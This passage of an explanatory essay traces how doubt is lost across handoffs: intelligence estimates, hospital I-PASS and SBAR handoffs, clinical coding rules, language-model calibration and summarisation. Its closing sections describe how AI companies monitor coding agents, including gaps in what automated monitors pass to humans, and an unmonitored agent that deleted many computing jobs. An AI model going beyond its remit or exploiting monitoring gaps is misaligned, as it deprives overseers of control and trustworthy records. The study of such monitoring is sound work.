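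A second worry is that decision-makers will mistake a numerical guess for a measurement and act too boldly on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read about proposed operations such as a raid to rescue hostages from a compound in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, and others that there was a 65 percent chance. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information.

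Numbers made some groups more cautious and did not make people bolder. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers. Among the other 208 officials, the overall difference in support was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody knows whether people became more cautious because they thought harder about the risks or because they disliked acting on numbers, and caution isn't always the right response.

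The second experiment partly supported the sceptics. Participants estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven set terms. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores that were 14 percent worse, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The gap was roughly half as large when the researchers interpreted the words in other reasonable ways. It was not statistically significant among the better-performing half of participants, so percentages seem to reduce accuracy most when careless people produce them.

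More recent evidence suggests that the overconfidence lies mostly in the judgements themselves. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, while those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Their errors were therefore larger for statements they thought likely than for those they thought unlikely. The bias was similar whether they answered in words or in numbers.

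Two-thirds of these officials would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to every question. Before starting, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. That is a useful gain for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent throughout.

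The survey measured quick intuitions, and analysts may do better when they have time. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were, if anything, not confident enough. From 2004 to 2011, Barnes also tried putting numbers beside the probability words in a Canadian unit's reports, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them. Barnes reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements. Someone with a split second to review a gun alert is more like the officials in the survey than like these analysts.

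### From intelligence reports to alerts

This advice is for stating probabilities, and an AI alert's score may not be one. The station's software gave the object on platform 2 a score of 0.71, but only 2 of the 902 past alerts with scores from 0.65 to 0.79 involved a weapon. A designer who treated the score as a probability might have the software print "likely gun (71%)", because American analysts call that range "likely" and the experiments recommend adding the number in brackets. That label would be wrong, and the number would make it more convincing.

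Kent's odds were a person's judgement of how probable an attack was, but a raw score becomes a likelihood only after someone has calibrated it against past alerts. The station is better placed to do this than an intelligence agency, because it has had 1,009 alerts and can find out within minutes whether most of them were real, whereas the question of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia in 1951 arose only once. The objection about false precision is weaker when the number comes from counting how many past alerts were real.

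It doesn't disappear, though, because guns are rare even among alerts. Of the station's five alerts with scores of 0.95 or above, four were real, which suggests an 80 percent likelihood. With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 30 percent to over 99 percent. The American practice of keeping likelihood and confidence in separate sentences works well here: "About four in five alerts like this have been real. We have only had five of them."

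Confidence also depends on the particular case, and the three things British analysts consider have rough equivalents at the station. The source is a single blurred clip, the reviewer examined it for a few seconds, and the man may have moved since. The most useful practice to borrow may be stating what would reduce the uncertainty. An officer or dispatcher who reads "A view from the second camera would settle it" knows what to do next, which they wouldn't know from "low confidence" or 0.71.

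The official words fit alerts badly. In the worked example of a million scans, an alert had a 0.9 percent chance of being true before anyone reviewed it, 0.05 percent after a dismissal and 30 percent after a confirmation. On the British scale, the first two are both a "remote chance", although one is about 20 times as likely as the other. The confirmed alert is "unlikely", a word that could easily lead a dispatcher to ignore a 30 percent chance of a gunman. Kent warned that calling a 30 percent chance of something important "improbable" would sound much more negative than the writer intended. "About 3 in 10 alerts like this are real" avoids that problem and is short enough to say over a radio.

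Participants in these experiments read or made estimates but did not have to pass them on, so the results don't show how long such a number would last. A figure in brackets may remain when a supervisor forwards a message but be lost when they summarise it by telephone, and a language model that rewrites the alert may change the probability word itself.

Kent's colleagues once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide its future nuclear material among weapons that didn't yet exist. They feared that someone would separate the tables from the written warnings, so they printed a notice in red across the tables telling readers not to use the figures without the full warning. A spoken alert can't carry a printed notice, so each person who passes it on has to remember to repeat the warning.

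## Hospital handoffs: what is lost and what protocols recover

In *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, Bhabra and colleagues (2007) passed details of 12 simulated patients through five consecutive handoffs, the same number as for the alert at the invented railway station. Only 2.5 percent of the information remained after the fifth handoff when people relied on speech alone, compared with 85.5 percent when they also took notes and 99 percent when they had a printed sheet of the patients' details.

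If people lost the same share at each handoff, those who only spoke kept about 48 percent of what they had heard each time, and those who took notes kept about 97 percent. When people only spoke, almost nothing was left after five handoffs.

The experiment counted facts, so it can't show what happens to doubt. If one doctor says "probably pneumonia" and the next says "pneumonia", the diagnosis is passed on but the uncertainty is lost. A printed sheet keeps the doubt only if its author wrote it down. If the sheet lists "pneumonia" for a patient who only might have it, 99 percent retention means that the overstatement is almost always passed on.

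Doctors also leave out a great deal at the first handoff. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024) studied 30 doctors at the University Hospitals of Geneva. Each took over simulated patients on a Friday evening, dealt with telephone calls from a nurse, and then handed six patients to a colleague. On average they passed on 52 percent of the items that three senior doctors considered essential, and 63 percent of what they said was not on the seniors' list. The more experienced doctors did no better than the trainees. Experts disagree about what is essential, so a different panel might have scored them higher. In an earlier study that Huber and colleagues cite, the most important fact about a patient failed to get across in 60 percent of cases, although the speaker was convinced that it had.

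### "Maybe", "clearly" and "of course"

Studies of German medical students come closer to measuring doubt. In *Implicit expression of uncertainty*, Gärtner, Berberat and colleagues (2020) looked for words that hint at how sure a speaker is without stating it. For one day, 67 students near the end of their course played new doctors, who saw five simulated patients, ordered tests, then handed the patients over to a real doctor. The researchers sorted the phrases that weakened or strengthened a claim into eight groups.

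| Effect on the claim | What the phrase implies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | It is a guess | "maybe", "suppose" |
| Weaker | Something is missing or unclear | "hard to say", "not yet" |
| Weaker | It may change | "at the moment", "relatively" |
| Weaker | The source may be unreliable | "she said" |
| Stronger | There is no choice | "in any case" |
| Stronger | The evidence is plain | "clearly", "definitely" |
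| Stronger | The matter is simple or absolute | "simply", "nothing at all" |
| Stronger | A test or an expert supports it | "confirmed" |

Some students used both kinds at once. One said that "of course" they could "maybe" order liver tests, which leaves the listener to work out how strongly the student felt.

*Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* (Gärtner, Prediger and colleagues, 2022) then counted these phrases in 261 handoffs by 87 final-year students. It found 1,879 that weakened a claim and 1,505 that strengthened one, an average of about 13 phrases per handoff in total.

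The weakening phrases seem to reflect real doubt. Students used the fewest for a woman with a twisted ovarian cyst and a man with an inflamed gallbladder, the two patients they most often diagnosed correctly. They used the most for an angry man whose severe stomach pain came from a rare form of migraine. But strengthening phrases followed much the same pattern, and students used the most of those for the angry man too. This may be partly because students talked longer about difficult patients and the researchers did not adjust their counts for length. Either way, a listener who heard many confident words could not conclude that the student was confident about the diagnosis.

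Students rarely mentioned where a claim came from, even less often than they expressed uncertainty. Only 7 percent of the phrases concerned a source's reliability, and only one student in 261 handoffs weakened a claim by pointing out that the evidence for it was missing. Gärtner and colleagues suggest that some students were still waiting for test results and so had little evidence to cite.

Harendza, Bacher and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same handoffs further in *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students*, dividing what the students said into 6,358 steps of reasoning. Most steps had no weakening or strengthening words. When students did modify a statement of fact, such as a test result, they strengthened it more often than they weakened it. They more often weakened implications, meaning conclusions about what the patient might have or what should be done next. That is reasonable,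 because a test result is usually more certain than its meaning. But it leaves much of the doubt in one small word beside the conclusion, and the next doctor will probably repeat the conclusion and may leave that word out.

Medical training gives students reasons to hint at doubt instead of stating it. Harendza and colleagues point out that medical schools prize correct answers and good grades, and that doctors often take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. Students therefore learn to mask their uncertainty. A reviewer of gun alerts whose manager counts mistakes may learn to do the same.

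Nobody knows how many of these hints the listeners noticed, but word choice can affect them. In an experiment cited by Gärtner and colleagues, students who received a case with the word "hypothesis" felt more anxious about the uncertainty than those who received the same case with the word "diagnosis". That anxiety may be useful if it makes someone check, but it also gives people a motive to prefer the firmer word.

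All the students were volunteers, and each patient changed hands only once. The German studies therefore measured doubt in a single handoff. Bhabra and colleagues followed information through a series of handoffs but did not measure doubt. An experiment that counted how many of the 1,879 weakening phrases survived four more handoffs would be more relevant to alerts than either.

### How a working diagnosis hardens

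A diagnosis can become more certain as it passes from person to person, much as "possible long gun" became "armed man, confirmed on camera" at the railway station. Doctors call this diagnostic momentum. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) describes it as the growing acceptance of a diagnosis as a patient moves through the health system, even though the evidence is still incomplete. It is related to anchoring (relying too heavily on a first impression) and premature closure (ending the search for a diagnosis too early). A single doctor can make either of those mistakes, but momentum usually involves several people, each of whom may be acting sensibly.

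In a hypothetical case, a man arrives in an emergency department at night with pain in his upper abdomen. The doctor thinks he probably has gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, but knows that a heart attack can cause the same pain. A first blood test for heart damage is normal, and a second is due in a few hours. To get him a bed, the doctor writes "gastritis" on the admission form.

The ward doctor reads the form and prescribes stomach medicine. The man feels a little better after a painkiller, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. By morning two doctors have written "gastritis" in the notes and the treatment seems to be working. The second blood test is still on the list, but it looks routine, and nobody on the day shift knows it is meant to check for a heart attack.

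The second doctor took the diagnosis from the first, so the second note added no evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so under Bayes' rule it should not change the odds of gastritis. A reader who mistakes the notes for independent opinions will raise those odds.

Treatment can also hide how ill someone was. Kshatri gives the example of a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, who arrives with very low blood pressure. Fluids bring the pressure back to normal before the patient reaches the ward. Unless someone tells the ward staff about the earlier readings, they see a stable patient and may not watch closely enough.

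Kshatri recommends handing over the reasoning along with the diagnosis. "CT abdomen pending" is a poor handoff because it doesn't explain what the scan is for. A better one adds that an infected, blocked kidney is still possible, that the scan is meant to rule it out, and that the receiver should call a urologist if the scan shows one.

Kshatri's article is a review by one emergency doctor, and its examples illustrate momentum but don't measure how often it happens. Growing confidence can also be justified, because test results arrive, treatments succeed or fail, and the third doctor often knows more than the first. The error is becoming more confident without new information. To find it, a researcher would need to know how sure each doctor was at each stage.

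Hospital records seldom state how certain the doctor was of a diagnosis. Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, examined 850 records that doctors below consultant grade wrote when admitting patients to the Royal London Hospital in March 2019. In 420 of them the doctor gave a single working diagnosis, and 309 of those (74 percent) contained no expression of doubt. Of the 420 diagnoses, 83 only named a symptom or laboratory result, such as chest pain, and so needed no expression of doubt. The other 337 named specific illnesses, and at least 67 percent of these were recorded without any expression of doubt.

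Doctors who listed only one diagnosis never called it definite or confirmed, so "pneumonia" on its own could mean that the doctor was sure or hadn't thought to say how sure they were. Doctors expressed doubt more often when they listed several diagnoses, with some doubt in 80 percent of those 430 records. Chen and colleagues could not compare the working diagnoses with the final ones, so they don't know how much doubt the doctors should have expressed.

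The researchers tried to sort the 111 single diagnoses that expressed doubt, using a scale based on the one American intelligence analysts use. They ended up with 74 of them in the categories "less likely" and "very unlikely", which is odd because a doctor would hardly choose an unlikely illness as the only working diagnosis. The doctors probably meant to express more confidence than the researchers read into their words.

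### When the rules require coders to drop the doubt

After a patient leaves hospital, a clinical coder translates the doctors' notes into standard disease codes. Hospitals use the codes to claim payment, and governments and researchers use them for statistics. The coder usually works only from the notes, and US rules for hospital inpatients require the coder to leave out any doubt the doctor wrote down.

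If a doctor describes a diagnosis at discharge as "probable", "possible" or even "still to be ruled out", the coder must "code the condition as if it existed or was established". This rule is in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026. The guidelines come from CMS, which runs the federal health insurance programmes, and NCHS, which collects health statistics.

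The rule is the opposite for outpatients. Coders may not record a "probable" diagnosis and must instead record whatever is certain, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" about two similar patients, the coded record will list pneumonia for the one admitted to hospital but only a cough and a fever for the one who went to a clinic.

If a doctor writes that an inpatient has either one illness or another, coders following the CMS and NCHS guidelines record both as if the doctor had confirmed them. For most diagnoses, coders also report whether the patient already had the illness on arrival, and their options include "unknown" and "clinically undetermined". They have no such option for whether the patient has the illness at all, so a coder can turn "possible pneumonia" into pneumonia and add that it was present on admission.

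The inpatient rule makes some sense for payment. *Coding rules for uncertain and "ruled out" diagnoses in ICD-10 and ICD-11* (Atolagbe, Romano and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rule lets a hospital be paid for treating a specific illness even when it has no definitive test result. Investigating a suspected heart attack can cost about as much as investigating a real one. But the codes stay in databases long after the hospital is paid. If developers train a sepsis detector on them, "possible sepsis" becomes an example of definite sepsis, and the detector's probabilities may be wrong from the start. The guidelines make exceptions for HIV, Zika and COVID-19, which coders may record only when a doctor has confirmed them.

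Doctors' verdicts can also be lost. The World Health Organization's version of the codes has an entry for patients whom doctors observed for a suspected heart attack and then cleared. Atolagbe and colleagues report that the American version omits this entry and several like it, so the codes may not show that a doctor considered a heart attack and ruled it out.

When a diagnosis is unclear, British coders must first ask the consultant, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If they can't get an answer, the NHS coding standards for 2024 tell them to record a diagnosis that doctors are treating or investigating, which notes may describe as "presumed" or "probable". The standards give the example of "probable myocardial infarction", which is coded as a heart attack. If the consultant is still choosing between several illnesses, which notes may indicate with "likely", coders record the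 main symptom instead, so the standards' example of "abdominal pain – likely appendicitis" is coded as abdominal pain.

Distinguishing between treating an illness and merely considering it is sensible, but "likely" and "probable" are a poor guide to the difference, because they mean the same thing on the British government's probability yardstick. Atolagbe and colleagues call the coding distinction "inexplicable".

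Other countries have different rules. The table shows how they apply to a patient whose only diagnosis at the end of a hospital stay is uncertain.

| Country | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| United States | The illness, as if established |
| Britain | The illness if "probable", the symptom if "likely" |
| Australia | The illness, but usually the symptoms if doctors suspect more than one |
| South Africa | The symptoms |
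| Canada | The illness, with the letter Q to mark it as unconfirmed |

Canada's solution uses one extra letter to record that a diagnosis is uncertain, while keeping the diagnosis itself. ICD-11, the newest international edition, similarly has extra codes that mark a diagnosis as "provisional" or as one of several possibilities, and some electronic health records have a separate status field for this. But the World Health Organization's guide to ICD-11 doesn't define either label, and under its rules coders still record a suspected main illness as established if they have no further information.

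### I-PASS, element by element

Coders apply their rules after the patient has left. The best-known attempt to improve what doctors tell each other during a hospital stay is I-PASS, a handoff format that Amy Starmer and colleagues developed in 2011. The table shows what each letter stands for and where a doctor could express doubt, using an invented patient with breathing trouble.

| Element | What it covers | Where doubt could go |
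|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", who may get worse | "Watcher, because we don't know the cause" |
| Patient summary | History, events so far, current assessment and plan | "Probably pneumonia, possibly a clot in the lung" |
| Action list | Tasks for the next shift | "Check the scan, which should settle it" |
| Situation awareness and contingency | What might happen and what to do then | "If her oxygen drops, think of a clot" |
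| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up the handoff and asks questions | "So you aren't sure it's pneumonia?" |

Doctors can express doubt in many places in the handoff, but none of the five elements is reserved for it. A doctor could say, "Unstable. Pneumonia. Antibiotics at ten. If her blood pressure falls, call intensive care." If the receiver repeated this back perfectly, they would have completed all five elements without mentioning that the pneumonia diagnosis was a guess.

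Illness severity is the easiest element to mistake for a measure of certainty. It describes how much danger the patient is in, and doctors can be sure or unsure about a patient at any level of severity. People who handle alerts can make the same mistake with the label "high priority". Police may have to respond quickly to a possible gun even if there is very probably no gun, but a dispatcher who sees only the priority may assume that the evidence is strong.

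The contingency element is a better place for doubt, because it turns a vague worry into an instruction. A night doctor who hears "if her oxygen drops, think of a clot" knows when to act, while one who hears only "possibly a clot" has to decide what to do about it. Synthesis by the receiver can also help. A receiver who sums up the handoff in their own words, instead of just reading it back as hospitals do with urgent test results, may notice that the speaker never explained how anyone knew it was pneumonia.

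Without training, doctors seldom use these two elements. The doctors in Geneva worked at a hospital with no set handoff format, and only 2 of the 30 had any handoff training. Huber and colleagues classified what the doctors said under the first four I-PASS headings.

| Element | Share of what the doctors said | Share of what the senior doctors thought essential |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | 6% | 2% |
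| Patient summary | 73% | 72% |
| Action list | 14% | 17% |
| Situation awareness and contingency | 7% | 9% |

The averages are close, but 54 percent of the handoffs contained no contingencies. That wasn't always a mistake, since the senior doctors listed none for three of the eight cases. When receiving handoffs, all 30 doctors asked questions, but only one summed up what they had heard, and only for one patient.

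### What happened when hospitals adopted it

The main evidence for I-PASS is a study that Starmer and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. They introduced the format to trainee doctors at nine hospitals, together with training, supervision and changes to working practices, and compared error rates before and after across more than 10,000 patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that trained research nurses reviewed all the medical records and orders on the study wards for errors, seven days a week. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm to patients) fell by 30 percent.

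These are large improvements for a change in how people talk to each other, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the programme's effect from that of other changes over the same period. Trainees gain experience, hospitals reorganise their staff, and people who know they are in a safety project may take more care for a while. A coincidence at one hospital wouldn't explain a fall across nine, but only a comparison with similar hospitals without the programme could show how much errors would have fallen anyway. The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from the five elements and how much from the training and supervision. Because the totals include errors of every kind, they don't show whether receivers became better at recognising a doubtful diagnosis.

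Later results are more mixed. Stenquist and colleagues adapted I-PASS for orthopaedic surgery at two large American trauma centres and checked 705 written handoffs over 18 months. Eight of the nine features they looked for became more common and stayed that way. But rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients admitted before the change and the 972 admitted six months after it. Sixty percent of the staff who answered a survey still believed the new format had reduced errors and near misses.

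The researchers offer several explanations. Patients return to hospital for many reasons besides a poor handoff, and fewer than 2,000 patients may be too few to reveal a small benefit. The researchers couldn't afford to have nurses search the records for errors, so they may have missed the kind of improvement the 2014 study found. They also checked only whether each feature was present in a handoff, not whether it was accurate.

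Two findings from the orthopaedic study bear on how staff communicate doubt. Staff labelled only 1.6 percent of patients as watchers, which the researchers thought was too few. Staff also used the contingency element less over time, perhaps because the term was unfamiliar or because most of their patients were stable.

A busy hospital in Atlanta had trouble getting doctors to use the I-PASS format. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79 percent of survey respondents were satisfied with handoffs during a trial of a written I-PASS form. But staff used the form only 45 percent of the time, and they stopped using it when the trial ended. The trial tested the format without the rest of the original programme.

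Interviews with 13 of the staff help explain the contradiction. They thought handoffs were important, and the trial had made them think harder about what the night shift needed to know. But they had to fill in the form for every patient, even stable ones, and some suspected that the night staff never opened it. One described "a ton of work with very little to no improvement". Most preferred to send a chat message about the few patients who worried them, partly because they could see that someone had received it.

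Kapuria and colleagues interviewed people who might cover 100 patients in a night. Someone who reviews hundreds of AI alerts would probably object just as strongly to filling in five boxes each time an umbrella sets one off. On a busy shift, reviewers would be more likely to keep using a single extra button for "probably harmless, but I'm not sure".

### SBAR, and a format that asks about doubt

SBAR is a shorter format with four parts: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Kshatri concludes that SBAR and I-PASS may make handoffs more reliable if hospitals adapt them to local practices, train their staff and have the receiver confirm the message. Hospitals using SBAR need to pay particular attention to confirmation because SBAR, unlike I-PASS, has no part for the receiver.

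The reviewer at the railway station could have used SBAR when phoning the supervisor: "There's a long object under a man's arm on platform 2. The camera software flagged it, and I've seen a few seconds of footage. I think it could be a tripod, but I can't rule out a gun. Please get a view from another camera." The assessment states the reviewer's doubt, and following the recommendation could reduce it. But "possible gunman, send the police" would also fit the format, and nothing in SBAR would prompt the supervisor to ask how sure the reviewer was.

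One format does include such a prompt, though doctors use it for teaching. In SNAPPS, a medical student summarises a case, narrows down the possible diagnoses and compares them. The student then has to ask the supervisor about anything still uncertain before planning the treatment and choosing a topic to study. Harendza and colleagues cite evidence that this helps students notice their own uncertainty. But SNAPPS works in a conversation with someone whose job is to answer questions, and few night doctors or police dispatchers have such a person to ask.

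Chen and colleagues suggest a quicker method, in which doctors rate their certainty from 1 to 10 in a box beneath the working diagnosis. They accept that doctors would use the scale differently from one another, and might change what they write if they knew researchers might study the ratings. But a hospital could compare the ratings with the final diagnoses to find out how often a diagnosis rated 9 is right, just as the station could check its scores against past alerts.

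## When a language model writes or summarises the alert

A language model can write the alert, so that the reviewer gets a paragraph of explanation instead of just a picture and a label. It can also summarise a long case file when one person hands the case to another.

Suppose the railway station buys software that writes its alerts. One might read: "A man on platform 2 is holding a long, dark object under his right arm, consistent with a rifle. Confidence: 90%." The reviewer can check this explanation against the clip, so it is more useful than a bare score of 0.71. But the object is also consistent with a tripod, and the model generated the 90 percent in the same way as the rest of the alert, without measuring anything. If a second model then shortens the alert for the supervisor, it may keep the rifle and the 90 percent but drop "consistent with".

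### Confidence in words and numbers

Researchers judge a language model's confidence from several signals, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating them as interchangeable. Models compute a probability for each token, the short pieces of text they write with. They can also state a confidence when asked, such as "80% sure", or show doubt by hedging or refusing to answer. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the other way round. Someone reading an alert usually sees only the stated confidence and the hedging.

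*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. Each model had to give an answer and the percentage chance that the answer was right. Some questions needed a long calculation. Others were impossible to work out, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows some of the Brier scores, where lower is better.

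| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, always with 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, so the near-tie at the top is weak evidence about people in general.

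Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models didn't always do better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its ratings were either close to 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent, so they were not much more informative than a simple "low" or "high". All three companies have released newer models since, and each needs its own test.

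According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small language models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. This matters because a company that screens millions of messages has good reason to use a small model, which is cheaper to run.

Even the best models in the table might be poorly calibrated on alerts, because fewer than 1 in 100 of the station's alerts involved a weapon, whereas a guess on the quiz is right a quarter of the time.

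Good calibration wouldn't be enough either. A model that wrote "0.9% likely" on every alert from the station would be almost perfectly calibrated but no more useful than a bare alert. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out this flaw in a common measure, expected calibration error. It averages the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so a model can get a perfect score by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

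The number also depends on the wording of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested requests for a probability on scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100 percent and 0 to 10, and requests that replaced "probability" with "confidence". Larger models' answers varied less across these versions. A supplier that rewords its prompt may therefore change what "90%" means even if the model stays the same, and the station would have to check the numbers against real outcomes again.

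Replacing the numbers with words doesn't avoid the problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gave 11 probability expressions to 19 models from major commercial and open-source families and compared their interpretations with those of people in 20 earlier studies. Most models were consistent when converting words to numbers and back, but a few did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. If one model writes "unlikely" and another converts it to a percentage for a dispatcher's screen, the dispatcher may see a number that nobody estimated.

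A model's stated confidence may be poor partly because it barely reflects information already inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the activity behind their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. The researchers read the accuracy signal and adjusted the model's activity so that the stated number matched it. This reduced calibration error in every model they tested, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models often lack.

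Another possible remedy is training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to base its stated confidence on how well its repeated answers agree. The planned experiment failed, and the researchers succeeded only with changes they made after seeing the results, so the success is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

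### Summaries that claim more than the original

A model can overstate a case file even if every fact in its summary comes from the file. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full articles on clinical studies. The models were versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, along with DeepSeek.

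They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader, and all three could do harm in an alert. The first drops a quantity, so "2 of the last 100 such objects were guns" becomes "such objects are guns". The second moves a finding from the past to the present, so "a man was holding a long object at 17:42" becomes "a man is holding a long object", although he may have left the platform. The third turns a finding into advice, so "the object could be a gun" becomes "send armed police".

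The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained at least one of these broader kinds of conclusion. The researchers tried a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step and a request to avoid inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
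| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Summaries differed from the originals by 45 to 60 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o, 26 to 67 for DeepSeek and 69 to 73 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude had the smallest differences, from −1 to 20 points, and the summaries from its three versions did not differ significantly from the originals. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest in the study date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

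Asking for accuracy made the problem worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee cut the odds by 76 percent by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0. But people who use a chatbot through its website often can't change this setting.

Summaries that experts wrote for doctors were not significantly broader than the full articles they summarised. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. That comparison covered versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but not Claude. The experts were also writing for publication, which is very different from a supervisor summarising an alert over the telephone.

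A broader conclusion can be right, and a change of tense may be harmless in a summary of a drug trial. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. They also didn't count lost words such as "possibly", so their rates don't measure the share of alerts that would lose their uncertainty.

### When one model's text becomes another's input

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested how text changes when models repeatedly rewrite each other's output. It passed texts through chains of translations, for example between English and Thai, with each translation becoming the next model's input. Longer chains distorted the text more, and adding languages or models often increased the distortion. A lower temperature and prompts that kept the model close to its source reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

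A message's meaning can also drift when it is retold in a single language. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 15 AI agents retold a message one after another and seemed to preserve it well. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that the agents had been told to pass it on "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the meaning faded significantly faster.

An instruction to be accurate helped in this experiment but backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's. The tasks differed, since the agents here retold a message while their models condensed a text, and so did the measures. *The PIMMUR Principles* measured how similar each version was to the original in overall meaning. A long message can stay very similar even when "possible gunman" becomes "gunman", so asking for accuracy may preserve the overall meaning but still lose the uncertainty.

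Some customers who check what an AI agent did are already reading one model's paraphrase of another. A blogger's summary of a company report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shortens many of the passages that Claude Fable 5 writes between its actions. This is meant to make it harder for competitors to train models on the originals. But if Fable writes "I think this is the test server" before deleting something, the shortened version could omit "I think", which a customer investigating the deletion would want to see.

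### What reaches the person who reviews an AI agent

Companies that monitor AI agents rely on models for most of the reviewing because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic describes searching about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for cybersecurity incidents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. A person working around the clock would need more than 17 years to review those, even at one minute per transcript.

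The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. This is a useful check because an earlier search had missed a whole set of transcripts, including those of the fourth incident, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar incidents Claude would miss. A transcript picked out by the first scan was also very unlikely to contain an incident, so the results depended almost entirely on Claude's verdicts.

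At OpenAI, the human response comes after four automated layers. IT Brief UK reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor received full conversations from the company's standard internal coding tools, including the instructions from users and developers, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. People saw only the interactions that appeared to be problems. This limits how much of their colleagues' work staff have to read, but they also don't see what the monitor wrongly passed as harmless.

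An agent's instructions can matter as much as its actions. In one case, OpenAI found that the wording of a developer's prompt had encouraged the unwanted behaviour. After the company changed the prompt, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. A reviewer who received only a description of the agent's actions might have blamed the agent alone.

According to the blogger's summary of Anthropic's routine monitoring, Claude Opus 4.6 reads only what an agent wrote, while Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt, but for only a sample of the traffic. A file deletion could look alarming in the agent's output alone but harmless alongside a prompt that asked for it. Another automated stage then removes false alarms and sends about 50 trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did) a week to researchers for manual review.

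A researcher with the trajectory can go back to the evidence, much as an officer can ask for the camera clip. Without a record, even a plausible explanation is hard to check. When an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs at Anthropic, the company believed the agent had been trying to delete only its own jobs, but could not confirm this because there was no monitoring record.

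Anthropic describes some specific weaknesses of this system only in an unredacted version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. The blogger's summary also omits how many of the 50 weekly trajectories turn out to be real problems, which an outsider would need to know to calculate the positive predictive value of the alerts that reach people. It leaves out whether the researchers see the earlier models' scores and reasons, too. If they do, their verdicts may not be independent of the models'. The automated stages may not be independent of each other either, since they read the same transcripts.

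### Copying some fields and rewriting the rest

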